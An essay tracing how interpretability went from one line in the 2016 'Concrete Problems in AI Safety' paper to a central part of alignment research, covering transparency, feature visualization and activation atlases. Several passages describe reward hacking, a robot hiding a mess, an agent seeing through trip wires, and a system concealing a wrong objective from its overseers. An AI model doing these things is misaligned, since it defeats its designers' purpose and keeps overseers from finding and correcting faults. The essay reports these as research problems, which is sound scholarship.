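# Interpretability in AI safety, from one line in the 2016 "Concrete Problems" paper to a central part of alignment strategy

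## Neural networks as black boxes and the 2016 list of accident problems

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how. It began as a small part of machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data, and is now one of the main lines of work in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems for the field, and interpretability was not one of them. The paper gave one line, among related topics near the end, to the question of how to understand what complicated systems are doing.

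### How a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, called neurons, sit in layers. For any given input each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs to the next. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, the number by which the later neuron multiplies the earlier one's activation. In the image network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied, each neuron adds up the weighted activations of the previous layer and then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, before that last step. With three inputs the formula is:

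activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

An invented neuron that crudely detects cars has three inputs, which come from earlier neurons that respond to windows, wheels and fur. The weights on these inputs are 0.8, 1.0 and −0.6, and the bias is −0.5. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it. A photograph of a car with a dog beside it produces activations of 2.0 for windows, 1.5 for wheels and 1.0 for fur. The sum is 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.0, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 2.0. A photograph of a dog on a windowsill produces activations of 0.5, 0 and 3.0. The sum is 0.4 + 0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.9, which ReLU turns into zero.

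A training procedure, not a person, chooses weights like 0.8 and −0.6. It starts from random values and adjusts all of them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, as a result, developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

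### Why having every weight is not enough

The car detector was easy to follow because its inputs were named "windows", "wheels" and "fur". Real networks don't come with such names, and without them the detector is just four numbers, which could belong to a neuron that detects anything.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the machine instructions are all there but the variable names and comments are gone. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but it is hard to determine what those values represent. Even a complete wiring map of a brain would show neuroscientists only which neurons are connected, not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits. The weights of an artificial network provide that information, but Voss and colleagues noted with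 some surprise that researchers had rarely looked at it beyond the first layer.

The first layer is the exception because, in an image network, its weights attach directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. In later layers, a weight is meaningful only to someone who already knows what the neurons at both ends respond to, which depends on other weights. Some important interactions also run through intermediate layers, so no single weight captures them. The number of connections is another obstacle. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights and left out a long tail of small ones, and they said they did not know how much they were missing as a result.

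A black box is usually a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inside is hidden. People apply the term to neural networks because their insides, though visible to anyone who holds the weights, are still unexplained. In practice, developers therefore judge a network by its outputs on test inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this method is weak because two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways, one relying on robust features of the input and the other on a shortcut. As an example of a shortcut, Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model could do very well on a test set full of photos of fishermen with their catch.

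### An image classifier and a language model

Two kinds of network recur in the research. InceptionV1 is an image classifier, which scores a photograph against a fixed set of categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a competition on a large collection of labelled photographs. Its layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, in order from the pixels upwards. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The link between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, for instance five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found a car detector in it whose weights increase its activation for windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. InceptionV1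 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

Language models are much larger and have a different layout, the transformer, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description that most later work has adopted. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. Each block of the model then adds to the total twice, first from an attention layer and then from an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the content of the stream before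 the block:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, a final step converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use a name from three sentences back.

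MLP layers work on each token's stream separately. They multiply it by one table of weights, apply a function such as ReLU, and multiply the result by a second table:

MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The numbers after ReLU and before W₂ are the activations of the language model's neurons, and each one comes from the same arithmetic as the invented car detector. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a fifty-layer model, the stream has received output from a hundred times as many neurons as it has entries, so they expected it to be unusually hard to interpret.

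### Accidents and their five sources

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use the usual shorthand, "alignment with human values". Amodei and colleagues organised their paper around accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. In an accident, the designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful results that the designer did not expect. The definition excludes deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders. Accidents and alignment failures overlap, but a machine with exactly the right goal can still cause an accident while it is learning.

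"Concrete Problems" focuses on problems that researchers could work on with the methods of the day. It argues that talk of superintelligent machines led to unnecessary speculation, and it draws most of its examples from a fictional robot that cleans an office. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The paper sorts the problems by where in the design process things went wrong.

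The designer may have written down the wrong objective. One possible result is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Another is reward hacking, in which the robot scores well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office could disable its own vision.

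The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer has a sound way to judge the robot's work, but it is impractical to use often. For example, the robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and set aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

The remaining accidents happen even though the objective is correct, because the system learned from too little data or the wrong data, or its model was too simple. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a change in conditions between training and use. A robot that learned to clean offices, for example, may be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent failures under distributional shift. Speech recognisers of the time did badly on noisy or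 accented recordings if they had trained only on small datasets, and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions.

All of these headings refer to things the designer supplies, namely an objective, a way of checking, data, and a model expressive enough for the task. None covers what the finished network has learned to compute. Similarly, the remedies proposed for side effects all work on what the robot is rewarded for or the information it has about people's wishes, and none requires anybody to read its weights. One idea was to penalise the robot for every change to its surroundings, though this would also give it an incentive to prevent changes made by anyone else. Another was to penalise it for getting into positions of influence, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics.

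This division of the subject was reasonable in 2016, when the systems were small and many of the failures were hypothetical. But it assumes that a designer who gets the inputs to training right doesn't need to understand what training produces.

### Different aims under the name of interpretability

People who say they work on interpretability may have quite different goals, and how surprising the 2016 list looks depends on which goal the reader has in mind.

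Many researchers want to explain a single decision to the person it affects, such as a customer who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan. Sharkey and colleagues say the question driving this work is "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The usual tools are attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. A saliency map, for example, estimates how sensitive a classifier's output is to each pixel of an image. Barez and colleagues consider such methods useful for triage and debugging, but caution that a map can highlight the region that mattered without showing how the network used it, and that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

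Engineers often want instead to find the cause of a fault they already know about or suspect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists debugging as a separate use of interpretability, in which developers trace faulty behaviour to a particular internal mechanism so that they can repair or retrain the model. Someone who suspects that a classifier identifies fish by looking for fingers knows what to search for and can tell when the search is over. But the method gives engineers no place to start looking for a fault that nobody has thought of.

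The most ambitious aim of interpretability is to reverse engineer a network's whole computation. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as a complete specification of what the network computes, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into steps. Researchers divide the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it. If the hypothesis fails, they revise either the description or how they divided the network. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when researchers can predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or use their knowledge of it to achieve some other practical goal.

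The algorithm a neural network learns need not resemble anything a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might solve such sums by carrying digits, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it.

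This may not be possible for a large network. *Curve Detectors*, a study of one family of neurons in InceptionV1, says there would be a path to complete reverse engineering if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits (groups of neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation). That is a strong condition, and much of the later research is about what to do when it fails. The work is also slow. Barez and colleagues note that it requires computing power, researchers' time and complex experiments, and recommend it as a complement to tests that need fewer resources.

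A full account of a network's computation could, in principle, expose a harmful property that nobody had thought to look for. Explaining one decision or searching for a known fault cannot promise that. Yet when Olah (2016) announced the list to the public in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, he described the five problems without mentioning looking inside networks. Four years later he was the first author of *Zoom In*, which asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. By the end of 2021, he and Amodei had both co-authored Elhage and colleagues' proposal to reverse engineer language models, partly in the hope of anticipating the safety problems of systems not yet built. Barez and colleagues warn that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is still largely untested. Why was reverse engineering not among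 the problems of 2016, and how did it become central to plans for alignment within a few years?

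## What the 2016 paper said about transparency

Amodei and colleagues used the word "transparency" three times in the text of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Only the use in the eighth of the paper's nine sections, a brief survey of related work, means roughly what researchers now call interpretability. The other two, in the sections on side effects and scalable oversight, refer to how an agent behaves.

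### One question and four citations

The survey starts with other communities that work on safety, such as the engineers who formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system. It then lists some "related problems in safety". The authors introduce these as themes in research on the social impacts of AI and say that many of them overlap with accidents. There are six: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each has a single question, and the one for transparency is "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" (ML is short for machine learning.)

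The paper cites four of its 170 references after the transparency question, which is about average for the list. Fairness and security have six each, policy has four, privacy has two and abuse has one.

Olah wrote one of the four works, the 2015 essay *Visualizing Representations*, and co-wrote another, "Inceptionism", a post from the same year on Google's research blog, with Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka. The other two are *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, and a paper by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, then only weeks old, on synthesizing the inputs that particular neurons respond to most. All four are about visualization, which means making pictures of what a network has learned, and none is about explaining a single decision to the person it affects. Under security, "Concrete Problems" also cites a paper Nguyen and Yosinski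 co-wrote on images that people cannot recognise but that networks classify with high confidence.

Below the list, Amodei and colleagues say that research on all these topics has "both urgency and great promise". They expect "fruitful intersection" with their own five problems but don't say where. In the introduction, they say they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they don't list transparency. Abuse is missing too, so it seems more likely that nobody checked one list against the other than that transparency mattered less to them.

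### Transparency as a way of behaving

The phrase "goal transparency" comes up among the remedies for negative side effects. It means that someone watching an agent can easily infer what the agent is trying to do. Amodei and colleagues suggest a "reward autoencoder" for this purpose and credit Greg Wayne with the idea. An ordinary autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the input is the agent's reward function and the code is its actions:

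reward function → actions → reconstructed reward function

Training would push the agent towards actions from which its goal can be correctly reconstructed. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room and smashes a vase on the way. An observer might conclude that its goal was to carry the box, to break vases, or both. If the robot goes round the vase, carrying the box is the only likely goal. Destructive actions make the goal harder to decode, so an agent trained to make its goal clear should cause fewer side effects.

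The observer in this scheme never looks inside the robot. If two robots both went round a blue vase, one because it had learned to protect fragile things and the other because it had learned to avoid blue things, they would count as equally transparent until they met a green vase, which only the first would go out of its way to avoid.

The other passing use of "transparency" is in a proposal for scalable oversight called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its score depends on all of them, so it has to find more readily available signals that predict the reward, such as whether the user looks pleased. "Concrete Problems" says this arrangement "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent". If a cleaning robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the real reward, and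 the robot loses a signal it needs. Transparency here means not hiding the results of one's work. The incentive also depends on the rare true evaluations being reliable, as the paper specifies, because the robot loses nothing by hiding a mess if those evaluations never find it.

"Concrete Problems" suggests guarding against reward hacking with a "trip wire", a deliberately planted weakness that the agent is able to exploit but would leave alone if it had the right objective. Designers would monitor the weakness and stop the agent as soon as it exploited it. This still tests the agent's behavior, and the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent could "see through" the trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere. The paper doesn't propose examining the agent's computation directly here, though this would be a natural place to do so.

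The proposal that deals most directly with a network's internals is "adversarial blinding", a training technique that prevents a model from holding information about a chosen variable. An agent with no information about how its reward is produced would struggle to tamper with the reward. The technique changes what the network represents without requiring anyone to find out what it represents.

Amodei still thought of opacity in terms of behaviour a year later. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he discussed a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets. The trained agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. Amodei concluded that the mapping from a reward function to the resulting behaviour can be "very opaque" to the person who wrote the function.

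He and Christiano had just published a partial remedy with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person repeatedly compares two short video clips of the agent and picks the better one, and a neural network learns from these choices what reward the person seems to have in mind. The person judges only what the agent does. The method also adds another black box to the system, because the learned reward is itself a neural network.

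### What the authors had already written about opacity

Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", had described opacity as a safety problem in its own right the year before. His *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) listed four engineering faults of machine learning models, the first of which was that they were "opaque". Many models had hundreds of thousands of parameters, he wrote, so it was difficult to understand how they made predictions. Practitioners usually examined each wrong prediction to find which inputs had influenced it most. Steinhardt did not think this approach was sustainable, since it took substantial effort even for systems with a narrow task.

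He called the other faults "monolithic", "fragile" and "poorly understood". Models were monolithic partly because they were opaque, since a black box has no separate parts that engineers can replace one at a time. They were fragile because their performance could collapse when the data changed. In one case he cited, a program that picks out names in text fell from 92% accuracy to 58% on a dataset that looked much the same. By "poorly understood" he meant that nobody could predict when a model would work in a new situation. He distinguished this from opacity, which concerns the internal workings of the system as it is now.

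Amodei and colleagues credit this essay as an inspiration for parts of their paper. The essay's concerns about fragility and the difficulty of predicting performance in new situations seem to have become the problem of distributional shift, which the paper covers with several pages of methods and a proposed experiment. The paper addresses opacity only in its one line about transparency.

Steinhardt had also given long-term reasons to care about opacity, listing opaque systems with cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons as ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. His example was the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in the stock market that he attributed to the opacity of automated trading. He warned that as systems became more complex, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene. He therefore made transparency one of his five directions for immediate research. He argued that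 making sure an AI system has good effects should be relatively easy if its decision process is transparent and relatively hard otherwise. He expected the hardest cases to be systems that reach decisions through long series of computations.

Steinhardt also credited Christiano with arguing for transparent AI and proposing a way to make the notion precise. Including Olah, for his visualizations, three of the paper's six authors had worked on transparency or argued for it before June 2016.

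### A rival agenda without transparency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, published its own agenda soon after the paper, titled *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It posed eight research questions and named "Concrete Problems" as a related agenda. Taylor and colleagues said theirs differed mainly in choosing broader and less explored topics, some of them entirely new. Even so, none of the eight questions is about understanding the inside of a trained network.

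The question closest to transparency is "informed oversight", or how to train a reinforcement learning system to take actions that help an overseer judge its performance. As with the reward autoencoder, the system is supposed to make itself easy to assess. The other questions include how to get a system to imitate people, how to limit its impact and how to keep it from pursuing its goal too intensely.

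Taylor and colleagues did describe a situation in which an overseer would very much want to look inside a system. If programmers discover that the system has the wrong objective, they will want to repair it. A system that is aware of this has an incentive to conceal the defect, because the repair would make its current objective less likely to be achieved. An overseer who relies on the system's behaviour could then be seeing only behaviour meant to hide the defect. Taylor and colleagues recommend designing objectives that remove this incentive, and systems that don't optimise so hard.

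Taylor and colleagues make a similar choice when they discuss a well-known parable about an army network that had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because the photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy ones, so it was only measuring brightness. Someone who could interpret the network's internal workings might have found this out directly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would notice the gap in its examples and ask the user about Soviet tanks on cloudy days. They mention transparency here only in passing, as something that may help people work with such a system once it becomes more complex.

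Transparency was already a familiar subject in 2016. That summer the White House held a series of symposia on AI, and Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers there often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, and that they kept returning to control, transparency and bias when they described their own research. This fits the 2016 paper's grouping of transparency with fairness and privacy. Researchers knew transparency as a concern about existing AI systems and their effects on society, and few seem to have considered it part of accident prevention.

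### Why transparency was not a sixth problem

Amodei and colleagues explain how they chose their problems but never say why transparency is not one of them. Any explanation has to be an inference from their stated criteria and what they said elsewhere.

Opacity doesn't fit well into a list that sorts problems by where the design process went wrong. A network can be opaque and do no harm, and when a robot breaks a vase, the cause is a bad objective or bad data, whether or not anyone can read its weights. On this view, interpretability is a tool for finding failures of every kind, so it doesn't belong in a list of causes. Amodei's account supports this view, since he said in the interview Conn published that he had started from four or five "ways to classify things that could go wrong" in a machine learning system. Olah's *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, likewise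 says the aim is a means of "enabling auditors to catch unanticipated safety problems". But he wrote that five years later, so it is weak evidence of what the authors were thinking in 2016.

They could have sorted the field differently, however. Steinhardt had counted opacity as a fault in itself, and a designer who can't see that a network has learned the wrong lesson will release it, so surely things go wrong at that point in the process too. Scalable oversight was on the list for a comparable reason, that people can't check enough of what the system does. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later list co-written by Schulman and Steinhardt, sorted problems by what researchers can do about hazards. One of its four headings was "Monitoring", which means identifying hazards.

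"Concrete Problems" also sought problems that were "ready for experimentation today", meaning that somebody could test an idea and learn from the result. Urgency had little to do with the choice, since Olah described all five problems as "minor issues today". Amodei thought the AI community had welcomed the paper because it posed safety in a way that let people "actually sit down and write a paper on it".

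Transparency passes this test in one sense, because the four works cited under it had already reported experiments on networks, but progress on it is harder to measure. For side effects, "Concrete Problems" proposes a simulated room full of vases, with a new random layout each time, to test whether an agent learns to avoid obstacles that nobody has told it about. For scalable oversight, it suggests giving an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as with reward in all of them. Researchers can score both experiments automatically. Scoring how well a person understands a network is much harder, and the paper doesn't suggest a way to do it. This may be partly why the paper left transparency out, though none of its authors said so.

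Another possible reason is the paper's interest in reinforcement learning. In its conclusion, "Concrete Problems" describes its subject as accidents in machine learning systems "and particularly reinforcement learning agents". It also argues that a system that only gives recommendations to people, such as a speech recogniser, can usually do limited harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do damage that nobody can correct in time. Much of the visualization work at the time was on image classifiers, which belong to the first group.

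The focus on agents cannot fully explain why the paper says so little about transparency, because its section on distributional shift is largely about classifiers and speech recognisers. In both of his interviews, Amodei's main example of distributional shift was a Google photo system that had labelled Black people as gorillas. Its training pictures had contained mostly white people, along with many animals. The classifier had caused real harm because of something it had learned or failed to learn. Amodei wanted a classifier that could recognise an unfamiliar kind of picture and be more cautious with it, but he did not suggest inspecting the network before release.

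If Amodei and his co-authors had thought of transparency as a safety problem, they would probably have presented it as one in "Concrete Problems", however immature the tools were. The paper includes other immature ideas. "Concrete Problems" calls its proposals on side effects and reward hacking preliminary and not fully fleshed out, and it suggests the reward autoencoder in three sentences, without any experiment. Still, the tools may have seemed too immature. They produced striking pictures, but it may not have been clear in 2016 that the pictures could show whether a system was safe. When Amodei introduced Olah, his main co-author, in the Conn interview, he mentioned Olah's visualizations and his blog posts explaining machine learning to a broad readership. That sounds like a description of a gifted teacher and gives no hint that the visualizations had anything to do with safety, but it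 was only a passing remark.

Sorting by cause therefore seems the most likely explanation. It is the only one based on a rule that "Concrete Problems" states for its whole list, and it explains why the paper praised transparency but left it to others. The difficulty of measuring success may have made it easier to leave the scheme unchanged. MIRI's agenda complicates any explanation based on readiness, since MIRI looked for unexplored topics and still didn't choose transparency. Alignment researchers in 2016 mostly thought about which objective to give a system and how to supervise it, and paid little attention to the trained network itself.

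Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that the five problems did not cover everything that could go wrong with powerful systems, and that he preferred to begin with those he could identify and work on. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (Kaufman, 2017), published the same month, summarizes a talk with him in which transparency had become a priority. Amodei named it and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail) as areas where he would like to see more work. Kaufman asked whether companies would do this research anyway, since they also want systems that behave as intended. Amodei replied that transparency and safety are difficult and bring more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so they tend to get too little investment. He added that there were more promising directions than researchers, and that what people explored depended heavily on their interests.

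Chris Olah was one of those interested in transparency. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared the networks to an alien organism that lands on Earth and can do remarkable things. He thought his research had to answer the question "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??", which is nearly the same question that had a single line in the 2016 paper.

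## Feature visualization and its use for finding errors

Olah's early attempts to answer that question used feature visualization, which means computing an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Dumitru Erhan and three co-authors introduced the technique in 2009, and many researchers still call it activation maximization. Some of the works that the 2016 paper cited under transparency used it. Feature visualization has exposed mistakes in image classifiers, but in experiments, people have learned more about a neuron from ordinary photographs than from the computed images.

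### From noise to a picture

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts an image to suit one neuron. The procedure starts with random noise, runs it through the network and records the neuron's activation. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every pixel moves a little in the direction that increases the activation, and the procedure repeats, often thousands of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for a single step, which in simpler notation is:

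x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the size of the step. In practice, researchers also penalise images that look unnatural, so the search is for the image x* that makes this difference as large as possible:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how much that counts.

An invented neuron with only two input pixels illustrates what the search finds. Its weights are 3 and 4, so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) for every image, so without a constraint the search would keep making the pixels brighter forever. Now suppose the image must have length 1, meaning x₁² + x₂² = 1. The image (1, 0) produces an activation of 3, and (0, 1) produces 4. The image with the highest activation is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights and produces 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

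A penalty can replace the fixed length. If the penalty is 2.5(x₁² + x₂²), the gradient of the whole objective is (3 − 5x₁, 4 − 5x₂). Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the image changes to (0.8, 0.4), then (0.7, 0.6), then (0.65, 0.7). The activation rises from 3 to 4, 4.5 and 4.75. The steps get smaller as the image approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the gradient is zero.

For this neuron, the finished picture is a scaled copy of the weights. A neuron deep inside a network depends on the pixels in a more complicated way, so its gradient changes as the image changes. Its activation may have many peaks, and the search climbs one it can reach from the starting noise, so different noise can lead to a different picture.

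### Keeping the picture natural

Optimising an image to excite a neuron, with no penalty or other restraint, usually produces fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compared these images to optical illusions and thought them closely related to adversarial examples. They did not fully understand where the patterns came from, but they suspected the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. These layers skip some positions or summarise small neighbourhoods, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Over thousands of small optimisation steps, that pattern can build up in the image.

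One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly after each step. This removes noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which a neuron may respond to.

Random transformations do less damage. Before each step, the procedure shifts, resizes and rotates the image by small random amounts. A noise pattern that works only when aligned exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, but a dog's ear remains recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

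They also switched from adjusting individual pixels to adjusting the strengths of a set of waves that make up the image, called a Fourier representation. The waves range from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ripples. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and they separated the colour channels in a similar way, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The best possible image stays the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the search makes large shapes more readily than fine noise. They ran the search for 2,560 steps. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the new representation only sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural images.

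A stronger option is to train a second network on real photographs and allow only images that it can generate. This produces the most realistic images, but it is hard to know which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. That is a serious drawback for finding errors. If a classifier has learned a distorted representation of a dumbbell, a generator trained only on normal dumbbells could remove the distortion from the image.

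Searching a dataset for photographs that activate the neuron takes less effort than computing an image, but *Feature Visualization* argues that a computed image separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' heads tend to show eyes, fur and a snout together, while a computed image needs to contain only what raises the activation.

A single computed image can mislead. One image computed for a neuron in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 shows two eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert computed several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including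 one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The same procedure also revealed a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, which makes it doubtful that single neurons are always the right thing to visualize.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known error that a visualization has exposed concerns an output class rather than a hidden neuron. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with an image of random noise and adjusted it to increase a classifier's score for a chosen category, such as bananas. This did not work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they chose dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

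Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and they suggested that visualization could help people correct such mistakes in training. They did not report testing the guess, for example by showing the network dumbbells on a bare floor or retraining it with such photographs. The pictures show that arms raised the dumbbell score, but not how often the network would make mistakes as a result.

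Finding the mistake did not require suspecting arms beforehand, only wondering whether the network had learned the category properly. But viewers could recognise the mistake because the category had a name and they knew what a dumbbell looks like. Hidden neurons have no names, so if a neuron in the middle of the network responded to arms and metal bars together, a viewer could not tell from its picture alone whether this was an error or a useful step towards recognising weightlifters.

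### Joining pictures to decisions

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues tried to connect hidden neurons to the network's final answer. In Google's announcement of the article, they said their 2017 work had been "missing something important", namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

Their solution was to combine visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to a result. For a neuron with activation aᵢ and a class with score s, they used a simple approximation:

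attribution ≈ aᵢ × ∂s/∂aᵢ

Suppose a neuron for floppy ears has an activation of 2.0, and each small increase in the activation raises the "Labrador retriever" score by half as much. The neuron's attribution is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. A neuron can be very active and still have an attribution near zero if the score hardly depends on it.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticises saliency maps, which apply the same kind of reasoning to pixels, because the meaning of one pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it and because a traditional map covers only one class at a time. Learning that a floppy ear mattered is more useful than learning that a particular brown pixel did. The new interface therefore labelled each active neuron with its visualization, ranked the neurons by their attribution and showed where in the photograph each had responded. A user could compare two possible labels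 for a photograph and see which detected features supported each.

As a debugging aid, this requires the user to supply a photograph and usually a question about it, such as why the network preferred one breed of dog to another. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that going through all the neurons with a slight effect on one output would take hours. They tried to shorten the work by using a mathematical procedure to merge neurons that tend to be active together into a few groups, but each image needs its own set of groups.

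In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others cast doubt on attribution itself. They tested saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which erases everything the network has learned. Some of the maps barely changed, so they couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. These maps may only trace the outlines of the object in the photograph, which look like a sensible explanation to a person who expects the network to use the object.

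Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues already accepted that many attribution methods were unreliable. They argued that attribution between neighbouring layers is more reliable because each step is close to simple addition. Over longer distances, they relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was far more consistent than attribution to pixels. They did not measure this difference, though it is plausible.

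### Noodles, baseballs and the activation atlas

The activation atlas came closer to finding faults that nobody was looking for. Researchers at Google and OpenAI described it in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. A standard algorithm then arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and computed a picture of each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supported.

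The result is a map of the combinations of neurons that the network uses, with animal heads in one region and lettering or fruit in others. A version for two classes arranges the pictures by which class they favour. In the version for grey whales and great white sharks, one odd picture on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. If the network was using one detector for both, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

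They found other mistakes in the same way. The network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives. It also associated noodles with woks, probably because its training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the model 45% of the time, and adding some other objects fooled it up to 93% of the time.

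To see whether these were lucky examples, the researchers tried ten pasted patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also pasted in squares of random noise for comparison, since any patch might change a label by covering part of the original object.

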